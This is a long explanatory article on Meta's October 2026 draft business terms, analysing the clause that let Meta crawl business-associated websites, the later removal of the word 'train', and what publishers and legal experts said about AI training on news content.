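# Meta's October 2026 business terms: the website-scraping clause reported by Nieman Lab and the removal of the word "train"

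## What Nieman Lab reported, and the background needed to follow it

In October 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, was about to replace the contract under which businesses use its services. On October 15 Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism at Harvard's Nieman Foundation, reported that the new contract would let Meta scrape websites "associated with" business accounts, and that Meta could use the wording to justify training AI on news sites. A day later Meta deleted the word "train" and narrowed the permitted uses to advertising and business products. On October 17 Nieman Lab published a second article, in which legal experts warned that the new wording still allowed broad scraping. The contract was due to take effect on October 30. Meta first postponed it to November 20, then on November 5 took the text down and postponed the change indefinitely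 (Tameez, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, 2026).

The first draft, which Nieman Lab reported on October 15, included the word "train". Meta removed the word in the revised draft it put up on October 16. Publishers objected mainly to two sentences. One, the crawling permission, set out which websites Meta could visit and copy from, and how. The other, the use permission, set out what Meta could do with the material afterwards.

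### Business accounts and the contracts behind them

A business account is an account that someone uses to run a page, advertise, message customers or otherwise do business on Meta's platforms. *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) quotes Nieman Lab's list of these uses, which included managing pages and groups, running advertisements, pushing marketing messages and using Meta's business dashboard. The definition covers organisations of any size, from a village newspaper with a Facebook page and no advertising budget to a supermarket chain.

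News organisations have these accounts because their readers spend time on Facebook and Instagram. A newspaper posts links to its stories, pays to promote a subscription offer and may run a WhatsApp channel, all of which count as business use. Nieman Lab wrote that virtually every news organisation has at least one such account, including Nieman Lab itself, so the contract would bind it too (quoted via Ars Technica in Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions*, 2026). In *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), the News/Media Alliance, a trade group of more than 2,000 American publishers, told Meta's chief executive that a publisher could refuse the terms only by abandoning Meta's business products and the audience that comes with them.

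The new contract changed nothing for private users. Meta can already scrape their public posts for AI training, according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press story. Business users, however, faced a permission that extended beyond Meta's platforms to their own websites.

Meta's Commercial Terms bind anyone who uses its products for business, even if they never buy an ad. The Self-Serve Ad Terms also apply to those who buy ads through Meta's own ordering tools. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) summarises a comparison of the old and new texts by the trade site Search Engine Journal. It found that before the October update, only the Self-Serve Ad Terms, dated August 2025, let Meta crawl advertisers' domains and URLs, while the Commercial Terms, dated March 2024, had no crawling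 clause. The older right has a fairly ordinary use, since Meta has reason to look at the pages its ads link to.

The drafts put a wider permission into both contracts. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026), the Search Engine Journal article, describes this as a widening of rights that ad buyers had already granted. That is right for ad buyers, but the permission was new for a newspaper that ran a page and bought no ads, because it had granted no such rights under the Commercial Terms.

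Meta was updating two narrower contracts at the same time, the Product Catalog Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. It named all four contracts in its pause notice, which Cole (2026) quotes in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*.

### Crawling, training and licences

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically. It fetches a page much as a browser does, saves the text and pictures, and follows the links to other pages. Copying content this way is called scraping. Much of it bothers nobody. Search engines could not exist without crawlers, and when someone shares a link on Facebook, a crawler fetches the headline and picture for the preview.

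A site's owner can object to a crawler through robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site that names crawlers and lists the pages each should avoid. A newspaper might use it to let a search engine in but ask Meta-ExternalAgent to stay out, which, Kubicki reports, Meta's documentation lists as its crawler for AI training. But robots.txt works only because the companies that run crawlers choose to program them to obey it, and a crawler that ignores the file will still get the page. To restrict access, a site can use a registration wall, which shows articles only to readers with an account, or a paywall, which shows them only to readers who pay.

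Training is the process that gives an AI model its abilities. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, a program feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. News sites are attractive sources of training text because they have a lot of edited prose and add more every day.

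The finished model does not store the articles as files, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from them. The only dependable way to remove one newspaper's contribution is to retrain the model without it. This is partly why the timing mattered so much to publishers. News/Media Alliance told Meta that once it had built their content into its products, the harm would be practically impossible to undo.

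An AI product can also use an article without training on it, by looking up the page when a user asks a question and summarising it in the answer. This may harm publishers more immediately than training does, because a reader who has the summary has less reason to open the article.

Both uses involve copying, and articles are under copyright. A licence is permission from a rights holder to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. AI companies, including Meta, have been buying licences from publishers. Under a March 2026 agreement, Meta pays News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, up to $50 million a year for three years for permission to scrape its American and British content and train AI on it, according to MediaPost's *News Corp. Signs Content Scraping Deal With Meta* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Kubicki notes that Google has a pilot programme that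 pays publishers for content in its AI features.

Meta may not legally need it. American copyright law has an exception called fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's consent, and judges apply it case by case. Heer observes that the results for AI training have been mixed so far. Meta won a copyright suit in 2025, while other cases against Meta and its competitors continue, according to TechCrunch reporting that Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) cites. While the law remains unsettled, a licence gives an AI company some certainty, and publishers can charge for that.

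A free permission inside a standard contract would cut into this business, which was the main point of the Ars Technica article. According to the excerpt on Slashdot, publishers might otherwise charge Meta millions in fees for continual access to their articles. News/Media Alliance cited a far bigger number, $1.9 billion a year, from a 2024 working paper by Haaris Mateen and colleagues on what Meta owes American publishers for news. That estimate leaves out AI, so it is a poor guide to the price of a training licence.

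### How Deck and Tameez made the report

In their October 15 report, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez quoted the coming contract, which Meta had posted on a public preview page with an effective date of October 30. They also asked three legal experts to review the text. Other people could check the quotations on the same page, and Search Engine Journal published its comparison with the old contracts the day after the report.

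The passage never mentioned AI, as Ars Technica pointed out, and the inference that it allowed AI training depends heavily on a single use of the word "train". The first draft let Meta use the content it collected to train, among other things, the Meta Company Products, Meta's defined term for its whole range of apps and services. Nieman Lab reported that Meta's terms of service count "AI at Meta" as one of those products, so the permission covered training Meta's AI on whatever its crawlers collected.

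The first draft did not limit "train" to advertising systems, and a court or an opposing lawyer would start from the text. But the word may have been meant more innocently, since Meta also trains the systems that choose which ads people see, and a lawyer drafting terms for advertisers could easily have had those in mind.

Of the three experts, James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell Law School, made the strongest claims about what the text meant. He told Nieman Lab that the draft clearly let Meta use anything on a news publisher's site as AI training material, and that Meta might be able to republish parts of it in competition with the publisher. He also said that the "test credentials", login details that the draft would let Meta create, would technically let the company "sign up as a fake user" and get behind a registration wall.

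Matt Topic, a media and intellectual property attorney at Loevy & Loevy, was less sure about the effect. He called the clause a remarkable provision to bury in terms of service and said it was unclear whether a court would enforce it. He advised publishers to assume that a court would. That advice is cautious and doesn't amount to a prediction that Meta would win.

Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, was more interested in how Meta would get the permission. He compared the arrangement to tying, the antitrust term for making customers take one thing to get another. Here, a business that wanted Meta's tools would also have to accept the scraping.

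The experts also told Nieman Lab that any AI training on the content would still depend on unsettled questions of fair use. This is hard to reconcile with Ars Technica's suggestion that the terms might give Meta permission however the courts rule. Meta has much less need of fair use if a publisher has validly agreed to the training, but it would still have to argue fair use if the agreement fails or does not cover a particular article. So a lot depends on whether Topic's doubt about enforcement is justified.

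Meta declined to answer Nieman Lab's list of questions. A public affairs spokesperson instead sent an email, which Bot Mutiny summarises. The spokesperson wrote that the update brought together crawling language that had previously been in several sets of terms, including those for generative AI in ads. The email also said that the update would not change how Meta crawls publishers, and that content owners could still manage access with robots.txt. According to Ars Technica, the spokesperson also told Nieman Lab that Meta had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring robots.txt. Meta declined to say whether the test credentials would get it past paywalls.

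Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, publicly called Nieman Lab's summary false. On October 16 he wrote on X that the update was meant to pull accurate information about products for sale on other websites, for use in ad and content recommendations, and was "not about scraping news sites".

Meta's explanation about bringing scattered language together is true in that the Self-Serve Ad Terms already contained a crawling right, but it does not account for businesses that had never bought an ad. The rest of Meta's answer concerned its conduct and plans, which Deck and Tameez had not reported on. Even if Stone was sincere about product listings, the draft could still have permitted everything Grimmelmann described. Saying "no plans" is also much weaker than making a promise in the contract, which News/Media Alliance later requested.

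Nieman Lab reported that, according to the three experts, the new terms as written "could be used to argue" that Meta can scrape news sites and train its AI products on the content. Its headline, *Meta's new commercial terms will allow the scraping of news sites, legal experts say*, was firmer, and other outlets that picked up the story hedged even less. Kubicki opens by saying the terms allow Meta to crawl business websites and train on the content, and Cole's headline calls them "AI training terms".

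Deck and Tameez did not report that Meta was scraping anyone under the new contract, which would not take effect for another two weeks, or any evidence that Meta intended to use the clause on news sites. Meta does openly scrape the web for AI training, using a crawler called Meta-ExternalAgent, and a site whose robots.txt has no rule for that crawler already lets it in. Under the first draft, though, a publisher that kept its Facebook page after October 30 would arguably have agreed to the scraping.

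## Which websites Meta could scrape, and how a business would have agreed

The crawling permission was one long sentence in Section 1 of the new Commercial Terms. *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing trade site PPC Land, printed the paragraph in full and reported that Meta had renamed the section from "Licences" to "Licences and rights you provide Meta". Meta did not change the sentence when it revised the terms on October 16. News/Media Alliance quoted the same words in its letter of October 22, and Southern (2026), in *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites*, wrote on October 26 that the permission had not changed.

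### What the sentence allowed

A business authorised "us (or any entity acting on our behalf)" to do the crawling, so Meta could hire another company to collect the pages. That company's crawler need not have a name that a site's owner would recognise as Meta's.

The terms permitted "automated software", such as "web scrapers, bots, robots, spiders, crawlers, and user agents". Most of these terms mean much the same thing, but "user agent" is broader. It is the technical term for any program that fetches web pages on someone's behalf, including an ordinary browser. It could plausibly include Muse, Meta's AI agent, which browses the web to carry out tasks. McKay (2026), in *Meta to Literally Every Business User*, suggests that Meta could use the terms to index business sites for Muse to navigate.

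Seven verbs followed: "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl". Accessing a page means opening it. Indexing means building a catalogue of pages so that software can search them. Caching means keeping a copy to avoid fetching the page again. "Analyze", "collect" and "retrieve" are vaguer and overlap. A search engine does nearly all of this, so the list alone is not alarming. But several of the verbs involve making and keeping copies, which copyright restricts, and the sentence set no limit on how many pages Meta could copy or how long it could keep the copies.

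Meta could do these things to "domains, web pages, or URLs (and any content available through them)". A domain is the address of a whole site, while a URL is the address of a single page or file. The words in brackets extend the permission to anything a visitor could reach through those addresses. In *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website*, a guide from a Sheffield technology consultancy, Heaton (2026) warns businesses that old pages, forgotten PDFs and staff profiles would all be covered.

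The sentence also let Meta "create test credentials". Companies make dummy accounts for routine reasons, such as checking that an online shop's checkout works. A Meta spokesperson told Ars Technica that the wording had previously appeared in Meta's Seller Agreement. But according to McKay, Ars Technica found that the older agreement seemed to cover only URLs that sellers submit to improve their listings. The drafts dropped that context. The sentence did not limit the credentials to testing, and Meta would create them itself instead of asking the site's owner for a login. Besides a newspaper's registration wall, Heaton says the credentials would open up customer portals, member areas and downloads behind a free login.

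Finally, Meta could "periodically pull updates". This makes sense for retailers, whose prices and stock change daily. A news publisher, however, would be agreeing in October to let Meta copy articles that its reporters had not yet written. The sentence set no interval between visits and no end date.

### Two ways a website could fall under the permission

The permission applied to any site "associated with your products or services", a phrase the drafts did not define. Rijo observes that a retailer could take it to mean only product pages, while a publisher, whose product is journalism, could take it to mean the entire site. Andy Stone's explanation that Meta wanted accurate information about products for sale fits the retailer well, but it gives a newspaper no protection because its articles are its products.

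A site can also be associated with a business's products without belonging to the business. Mean CEO's *Using Facebook or Instagram for Business?*, a post on a blog for startups, describes reporting by Stephen Beale, the founder and editor of The Steampunk Explorer. Beale published the clause on October 14, a day before Nieman Lab, and asked what it meant for people who sell their work online. A lawyer told him that a broad reading of "any content" might cover the music, videos and e-books that creators put on Amazon or Bandcamp, but that a narrower reading was possible. The narrower reading seems better on the question of access, since a novelist can't let Meta's crawlers into Amazon. But the broad reading isn't absurd, because a novelist who owns the copyright in a book can permit someone to copy it.

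The alternative wording covered pages "made available through your or users' use of Meta Company Products and services". The "your" part clearly applies when a newspaper posts a link to a story on its Facebook page, because the newspaper is making the story available through its own use of Facebook.

"Users'" is much less clear, because the sentence did not limit it to a business's customers or followers. Anyone with a Facebook account is a user. If a reader posts a link to an article, the reader's friends can open the article through it, so the article has arguably become available through a user's use of Facebook. News/Media Alliance read the sentence this way and told Mark Zuckerberg that the claimed licence appeared to cover every article "that a reader shares".

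People on Facebook share links to almost everything, though. If the wording were taken literally and every shared page qualified, each business account would be authorising Meta to crawl a large part of the public web, including the sites of competitors and strangers. Rijo notes that the text did not explain how a business could grant permission for sites it does not operate. In general it can't, because permission has to come from someone entitled to give it.

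A court might well confine the wording to the business's own pages for that reason. Even then, it could add pages with no obvious link to a product or service, such as a newspaper's appeal for a local charity, once somebody had shared them. It would also give Meta a second argument if a publisher disputed that a page was "associated with" its products. Whoever drafted the sentence may have been thinking only of the pages that people reach by tapping on ads, shop listings and messages, but it contained no such limit.

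Meta and its users were already at odds over links. McKay reports that Meta had recently introduced Meta One, a paid subscription that lets some Facebook and Instagram users get around new limits on posting external links. Nieman Lab remarked that Meta was now charging people to post links to content that Meta would be allowed to crawl for free. Meta had exempted some publishers from the scheme, at least for now.

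### The older contracts and Meta's "no change" statement

Meta defended the update with one claim about its contracts and one about its conduct, either of which could be true without the other. It said it had merely consolidated existing contract language. After the October 16 edit, it added that the crawling terms it had consolidated "only applied to our ads and business products", as quoted in *'We’ve Heard You': Meta Tweaks Controversial Website-Scraping Terms Slightly* (Pearl, 2026). On its conduct, Stone and another spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said there was "no change to how Meta uses web crawlers", according to Bot Mutiny.

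Rijo compared the first draft with the Commercial Terms of March 6, 2024 and found nothing like the crawling paragraph in the older text. Section 1 of the older terms had four sentences, all about content that businesses put on Meta's services. *IP license grant for commercial content*, a record from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, gives the wording as of October 6, 2026, under which the business licensed content that "you share, post, or upload on or in connection with our Meta Products".

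Those verbs all describe something the business does with Meta's products, which doesn't include publishing an article on its own website. A lawyer for Meta might try to stretch "in connection with" to cover the article behind a posted link, but the newspaper has posted only the link. A licence to use content that someone has handed over also does not give permission to go and fetch more.

Meta made a smaller change to the same section. The 2024 text required businesses to secure the rights Meta needed to display, distribute and deliver what they uploaded. According to Rijo, the draft added the right to "create derivative works", meaning adaptations such as translations or edited versions. Most of the rest of the document kept the same wording, which made the crawling paragraph easy to spot. Mean CEO quotes Beale, who compared the two versions in Microsoft Word, as saying that it "immediately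 jumped out".

Crawling language did exist in other Meta contracts, as the company said. The table sets out what each one allowed.

| Contract | Who agrees to it | What Meta could crawl | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, March 6, 2024 | Anyone who uses Meta's products for business | No crawling clause | Rijo; Kubicki |
| Product Catalog Terms | Businesses that use Meta's product catalogues | No mention of crawling | Mean CEO, citing Beale |
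| Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, 2024 | Advertisers who use Meta's AI tools to make ads | URLs the advertiser provides with its ads, for use in connection with those ads | Mean CEO |
| Self-Serve Ad Terms, August 22, 2025 | Those who buy ads through Meta's own tools | Advertisers' domains and URLs | Kubicki |
| Seller Agreement | Sellers who list products with Meta | URLs the seller submits to improve its listings, with test credentials | McKay, citing Ars Technica |
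| Drafts of the Commercial Terms, October 2026 | Anyone who uses Meta's products for business | Sites associated with the business's products or services, or made available through its or users' use of Meta, with test credentials and return visits | Rijo |

Most parts of the crawling permission had a precedent, but the older contracts granted each one to Meta within narrower limits. A seller had agreed to provide test credentials for pages it had submitted, and an advertiser had agreed to let Meta crawl its own domain. "Consolidated" understates the change, because the drafts also removed those limits and applied the combined permission to every business user.

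Meta's own description of the merger further weakens the claim. Meta said in its announcement, which Mean CEO quotes via Beale, that it was merging contracts to "reduce overlap between our agreements". The Commercial Terms would absorb the Product Catalog Terms, and the Self-Serve Ad Terms would absorb the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. The crawling language was on the advertising side. The Product Catalog Terms had none, according to Beale, so the merger as Meta described it does not explain how a crawling clause got into the Commercial Terms. Beale asked a Meta spokesperson to show him where the language had appeared before, and was still waiting after three emails.

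Meta had a better case with ad buyers. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, reports that the ad terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, "including for training". A newspaper that buys ads through Meta's own tools had therefore agreed to a good part of what alarmed publishers in October. It is still bound by those terms, because the notice pausing the update, which Tameez quotes, left them in effect. The drafts widened the ad terms too, but they would have changed far less for such a newspaper than for one that had never bought an ad.

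The statement about Meta's crawlers may well have been true of the company's conduct. A program can fetch a public page whether or not the page's owner has signed anything. *Web crawlers*, Meta's documentation for website owners, describes Meta-WebIndexer, which "navigates the web" to improve Meta AI's search results. If Meta sent the same crawlers to the same pages on October 31 as it had the day before, Stone and Roberts were right.

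The update would have changed Meta's legal position. McKay reads it as an effort to strengthen the company's legal basis for scraping it already does on an enormous scale. If a publisher with no ad contract sued over copied articles in September, it could say it had never agreed to the copying, and Meta would need another defence, such as fair use. In November, Meta could have answered the same publisher by citing the Commercial Terms.

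If the drafts had taken effect, Meta could also have changed its practice later under the same contract. It could have started opening accounts on newspapers' sites a year later, and nobody could have accused it of having lied in October 2026. News/Media Alliance told Zuckerberg that the new language was a clear change from the previous terms, which is correct for businesses that buy no ads.

### Agreeing by carrying on

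According to News/Media Alliance, under Section 7 of the draft a business accepted the terms by continuing to use Meta's products. Heaton notes that there was no box to tick. Beale saw a notice of the update on October 2 in Meta Business Suite, the dashboard for managing business accounts. The terms were due to take effect on October 30, and from then a company could have agreed by publishing a post or answering a customer on WhatsApp, even if it had missed the notice.

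The notice appears to whoever manages the Meta account, but the permission concerns the website, which is often someone else's responsibility. Heaton advises directors to find out who controls their company's account and agrees to its terms, and says that at many small firms it is a former marketing agency. At a newspaper it might be a social media editor, who would not normally have the authority to license the archive.

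Heaton also tells businesses to check whether their websites carry anything they only have a licence to use, such as stock photographs or a partner's material. Newspapers carry a lot of licensed material, including wire stories, agency pictures and syndicated columns. A licence to publish a photograph does not necessarily include the right to let Meta copy it, but the draft covered "any content" and made no exception for licensed material.

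The only stated way for a business to refuse was to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". Meta's American notice put "please" before these words and the British text put "you may", with no practical difference. Because the wording covered all business use, a publisher could not escape the crawling permission by giving up advertising but keeping its Facebook page, or by closing the page but keeping WhatsApp.

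Changing the type of account would not have helped either. Heaton quotes the contract as applying to business use "regardless of the entity type", so it could cover a charity as well as a company. An editor who moved the newspaper's posts to a personal profile would presumably still have been using Facebook for business. The general Terms of Service could not override this, because the Commercial Terms governed business use wherever the two conflicted, under a rule in the 2024 contract that ConductAtlas quotes.

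Mean CEO found that the draft let businesses opt out of the arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A business could keep its account if it declined arbitration, but not if it declined crawling. According to the Associated Press, critics complained that the terms would apply to every business client, whatever its objections, and that Meta would pay nothing for the material.

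Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The Register that he teaches students to give users "a bona fide option to reject the terms" when a company amends them. Without one, he said, the user has only a Hobson's choice, meaning they can take what is offered or get nothing. McKay quotes the remark. Leaving Facebook might count as a bona fide option for a business with plenty of other ways to reach customers, but less plausibly for a local newspaper that finds many of its readers there.

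News/Media Alliance tried to refuse the terms on its members' behalf, although the draft had no provision for this. Its letter said that if Meta adopted the terms over its members' objections, those members did not consent and reserved their legal rights. It also asked Meta to let publishers opt in to scraping separately from using its business products. Under the draft, a publisher that relied on the letter and kept posting would still have accepted the terms, so a court would have had to decide whether the objection or the posting counted.

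### A newspaper that buys no ads

Suppose a regional newspaper runs a Facebook page and has never bought an ad. It publishes an investigation into the county hospital on its website, where anyone can read it. The newspaper does not post the story to Facebook, but a reader pastes the link into a local group.

Under the 2024 terms, Meta's contract with the newspaper would let it do very little with the article. Its crawler for link previews, facebookexternalhit, would probably visit the article at once, which the newspaper is likely to welcome. But the newspaper has not shared, posted or uploaded the article, so the licence in the Commercial Terms does not apply. The reader can't license the article either, because they don't own it. The Self-Serve Ad Terms don't apply because the newspaper has bought no ads. If Meta copied the full text for some other purpose, it would have to rely on copyright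 law rather than the newspaper's agreement.

The answer changes only slightly if the newspaper posts the link itself. Meta then has a licence for the post, including any photograph uploaded with it, but the investigation remains on the newspaper's site. Buying a single ad would make more difference. If the newspaper had once paid to promote its subscriptions through Meta's ordering tools, it would have accepted the Self-Serve Ad Terms, and Meta could point to its existing right to crawl advertisers' domains.

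If the drafts had taken effect on October 30 and the newspaper had kept using its page, Meta could have claimed permission to crawl the newspaper's entire site, arguing that journalism is the newspaper's product. That permission would have covered the hospital story and the rest of the archive, whether or not anyone had shared them. Meta could have returned for corrections and follow-up stories. If the newspaper had later put the investigation behind a free registration wall, Meta could have argued that it was entitled to create an account and keep reading.

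The reader's post would matter less than the outcry over shared links implied, because Meta could already claim the article as "associated with" the newspaper's products. The post would give Meta another argument, but that argument would be important only if the newspaper persuaded a court to read the phrase narrowly, for example as covering the subscription pages and not the journalism.

If the reader had instead linked to a rival weekly with no Meta accounts, the most literal reading of "users' use" would mean that the regional newspaper had authorised Meta to crawl its competitor. That argument ought to fail, because the weekly had agreed to nothing and the newspaper had no power to agree for it. Meta would then be no better off than under the 2024 terms. The same problem would arise on the newspaper's own site if the hospital story carried a freelance photographer's pictures and the newspaper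 had bought only the right to publish them.

To avoid giving the permission, the newspaper would have had to stop using its Facebook page by October 30, along with any WhatsApp channel or Instagram account it ran for business. Its readers could still have shared its stories on Facebook, and Meta's crawlers could still have visited its public web pages, but Meta would not have had the newspaper's agreement to rely on.

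## What Meta could do with the content, before and after "train" was removed

After the crawling permission, which covered how Meta could obtain a newspaper's pages, the next sentence of Section 1 set out what Meta could do with them. Meta rewrote this use permission on October 16. The first draft, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's report, let Meta use "any content" from the sites it crawled to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. The revised draft removed "train" and referred to Meta's "advertising and business products" instead of its products in general.

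### The first draft, verb by verb

Providing a product means running it day to day, such as by showing a shop's current price in an ad. Developing one means building it, and improving one means making it work better. "Research" is broader because it need not lead to a product. It could mean a study of how online shops arrange their pages, or an experiment with a new kind of AI model. "Integrity" is Meta's usual word for keeping fraud, spam and other abuse off its platforms, so it would cover a crawler that checks whether an ad leads to a fake shop.

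"Train" refers to a particular step in making an AI model, while the other verbs could appear in almost any software company's terms. It is slightly clumsy to talk of training the Meta Company Products, since people train models rather than apps, but the wording can hardly mean anything except training the models inside those products.

News/Media Alliance told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's definition of those products covered "current or future" sites and apps, including the Muse agent. Meta could therefore have copied an article in November 2026 and used it years later in a product it had not thought of at the time.

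Meta had one textual argument for a narrower reading. The sentence ended by referring to products, services and features "provided under these Commercial Terms and any other applicable supplemental terms". If that phrase describes the whole list, the first draft covered only what Meta supplies to businesses, which is roughly what the company later said it had meant. But the phrase can also be read as describing only the "services" and "features", which leaves the Meta Company Products without that limit. American courts have competing rules of thumb for interpreting lists like this one.

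Even the narrower reading would have allowed many uses of the content for AI. Rijo (2026), in *Meta grants itself the right to crawl advertisers' websites for AI*, notes that the draft had a new section on AI features and that five sets of supplemental terms were attached to another section. Meta would therefore have been providing AI features to businesses under this contract. Because the Commercial Terms governed any business use of Meta's products, they arguably also covered a florist who asked Meta AI to write a caption for the shop's page.

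### When Meta made the edit, and how much it changed

Nieman Lab dates the edit to Friday, October 16. Tameez gives that date, and *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) quotes Nieman Lab's follow-up article of October 17, which says Meta published the revision on "Friday afternoon". Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, dates the change to Saturday, October 17.

Meta almost certainly made the edit on Friday. Pearl reports that the changes came late that day, and quotes a statement Meta gave the same day to the Mercury News, a Californian newspaper. Meta would hardly have said then that it had clarified the terms if it did so only on Saturday. Rijo published the full clause, with "train" still in it, shortly after 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, which fits an edit later that afternoon. Bot Mutiny probably mistook the date of The Verge's report for the date of the edit.

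Reports disagree about how much Meta removed. According to Bot Mutiny, The Verge reported that Meta deleted the whole sentence permitting it to use the content. If so, Meta would have kept the right to collect pages but given up any stated right to use them, a far bigger concession than dropping a word. Nieman Lab reported a smaller change, in which Meta removed "train" from the list of uses and limited the remaining uses to advertising and business products.

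Nieman Lab's version fits the evidence better. In its Friday statement, Meta said of the limit to ads and business products that it had "clarified that in the terms themselves", which it could not have done by deletion alone. Pearl found the new phrase in the preview after the edit, and News/Media Alliance quoted the new wording on October 22. Southern (2026), in *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl*, also reported on October 19 that Meta had removed training and kept the permission to crawl. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping*, still quoted the crawling permission on October 18. The Verge's description is true in the sense that the original sentence disappeared, but Meta replaced it with another.

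As News/Media Alliance quotes it, the replacement let Meta use the content to "develop, improve, research, and maintain advertising and business products". The first three verbs had not changed, but "maintain the integrity of" had become "maintain", which is if anything broader, since maintaining a product includes ordinary upkeep as well as fighting fraud. "Provide" does not appear in the quotation, though the quotation may start partway through the list. If "provide" was removed, Meta would have lost little, because showing the correct price in an ad, for example, also improves an advertising product.

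### The two purposes in the News/Media Alliance letter

The same letter to Zuckerberg quotes a much broader purpose before it gets to the narrower wording. It says the terms let Meta use publishers' content to "provide, develop, improve, research, and maintain Meta Company Products". If both purposes had applied to scraped articles, the edit would have achieved nothing, because Meta could have relied on the broader one.

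They probably applied to different material. Rijo's October 16 article quotes another new sentence from Section 1, about the content that businesses themselves put on Meta's platforms. That sentence let Meta use this content in the ways set out elsewhere in its terms, for example to "provide, develop, improve, research and maintain" the Meta Company Products. The broad quotation in the letter has the same verbs as this sentence. The first draft's use permission was different, with "train" in the list and "the integrity of" after "maintain".

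So the revised draft very likely kept both purposes. Meta could use content a newspaper posted on Facebook for any of its products, but it could use content scraped from the newspaper's own site only for advertising and business products. News/Media Alliance did not make this distinction and referred to "publishers' content", which makes the revised draft look broader than it was.

Its members still had some reason to care about the broader sentence. Newspapers post videos, photographs and sometimes the whole text of short items on Meta's platforms, and under the draft Meta could have used all of it to develop Meta AI. Link previews are less clear, because the headline and picture come from the newspaper's own site. Meta might say the newspaper had posted the preview, while the newspaper might say it had posted only a link. Little text is at stake, but a news photograph can be worth more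 than the article it accompanies.

### Why training remained possible

The terms listed what Meta could do with the content. Deleting "train" from that list removed Meta's express permission to train AI models on the content, but Meta did not add a promise not to do so. Sam Quigley, a spokesperson for News/Media Alliance, told the Mercury News, in remarks that Pearl quotes, that Meta "may have taken out training from the listed uses" but that without an express exclusion training was "still potentially on the table".

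The remaining verbs could cover a good deal of training. Engineers develop a language model mainly by training it. They improve it by training it further, often on newer or better text, and researchers train small models to find out which methods work. A lawyer for Meta could reasonably argue that developing an AI model includes training it.

If a court disagreed and held that the remaining verbs did not include training, Meta would lack the publisher's agreement to train, but training anyway would not necessarily break the contract. Meta would have to rely on copyright law, including fair use, as it would with any website whose owner has signed nothing. A publisher could reasonably argue that Meta, by listing certain purposes, had implicitly promised to keep to them, but an express ban on training would have been much safer for the publisher.

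Deleting "train" also didn't change whether AI agents could look up an article and summarise it without training on it. If such an agent counts as a business product, the revised draft permitted this about as clearly as the first.

Deck and Tameez consulted legal experts again after the edit and published the second warning on October 17. The experts said the revised terms would still allow broad scraping and might override robots.txt. James Grimmelmann of Cornell objected in particular to the phrase about developing "advertising and business products", which he called "still broad enough to drive a truck through". News/Media Alliance repeated the remark in its letter five days later.

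Grimmelmann's second warning was weaker than his first. On October 15 he said the draft clearly gave Meta permission to train AI on anything on a publisher's site. After Meta removed "train", he objected that the wording ruled out so little. That criticism is fair, but a publisher could still argue that the wording doesn't cover a particular use.

Much of the breadth comes from the phrase "advertising and business products", which the revised draft did not define. Even read narrowly, the phrase covers the tools that businesses use to buy ads, list goods and answer messages, and those tools already contain generative AI. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports complaints from agencies that Advantage+, Meta's automated advertising system, was adding translations and AI images to ads when the agencies had not opted in. One agency, Exverus, pulled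 live ads. A model that makes pictures for ads is an advertising product by any sensible definition, so Meta could have argued that it was allowed to use a newspaper's photographs to develop one.

Muse is harder to classify. Consumers can use it, but McKay says Meta is also pitching it as an all-purpose business agent. McKay suggested that the first draft could let Meta train Muse on how real businesses lay out their sites. After the edit, Meta could have called Muse a business product and cited its own marketing as support. News/Media Alliance adds that the new terms incorporated Meta's "Business Agents" tools by reference, which makes it hard to argue that AI agents were entirely outside the contract.

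It seems a stretch to read the terms even more widely and count Facebook itself as an advertising product because it makes its money from ads. The words "advertising and business" would then exclude almost nothing, and courts generally try to avoid readings that make words pointless.

### The argument that the edit was a real concession

The edit made it harder for Meta to defend training its public chatbot on a newspaper's archive. Under the first draft, Meta could have pointed to the word "train" and to a definition that included its AI products. Under the revised draft, it would have had to persuade a court that "develop" includes training and that a chatbot for the general public is an advertising or business product. The second point looks especially difficult to prove. Quigley accepted that the new language limited what Meta could use the content for but objected that it did not limit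 the crawling.

A publisher could also use the deletion as evidence. Courts interpreting an unclear contract sometimes look at what the drafter deleted. Meta wrote "train", publishers objected, and Meta removed the word a day after Nieman Lab's report, with a statement that began "We've heard you". If Meta later claimed that "develop" had included training all along, a judge might well ask why it deleted "train". Courts also tend to read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, and Meta alone wrote these terms.

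Other parts of Meta's contracts would help the publisher. The first draft listed very similar verbs for posted content and scraped content, but included "train" only for scraped content, which suggests that whoever drafted it thought the word added something. Southern reports that the ad terms still in force also mention training expressly, so Meta evidently can ask for that permission explicitly when it wants it.

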